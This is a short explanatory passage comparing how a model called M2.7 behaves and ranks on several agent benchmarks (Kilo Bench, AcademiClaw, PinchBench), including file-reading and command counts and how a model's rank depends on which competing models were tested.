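Kilo described M2.7 as a model that reads extensively first. In AcademiClaw, M2.7 opened an average of 6.3 files per task with the reading tool and ran 24.0 commands, while Opus opened 12.9 files and ran 11.9 commands. Lu and colleagues concluded that M2.7 leaned towards acting first. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can also use commands to read files. But M2.7 may instead work differently in OpenClaw's scaffold than in Kilo's.

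A model's rank also depends on which other models the tester included. M2.7 could come second on Kilo Bench because the test included none of the leading American models. In AcademiClaw, four of the five other models were American flagships or close to it. On PinchBench, M2.7 was also behind Opus and GPT-5.4, but ahead of 45 other models.
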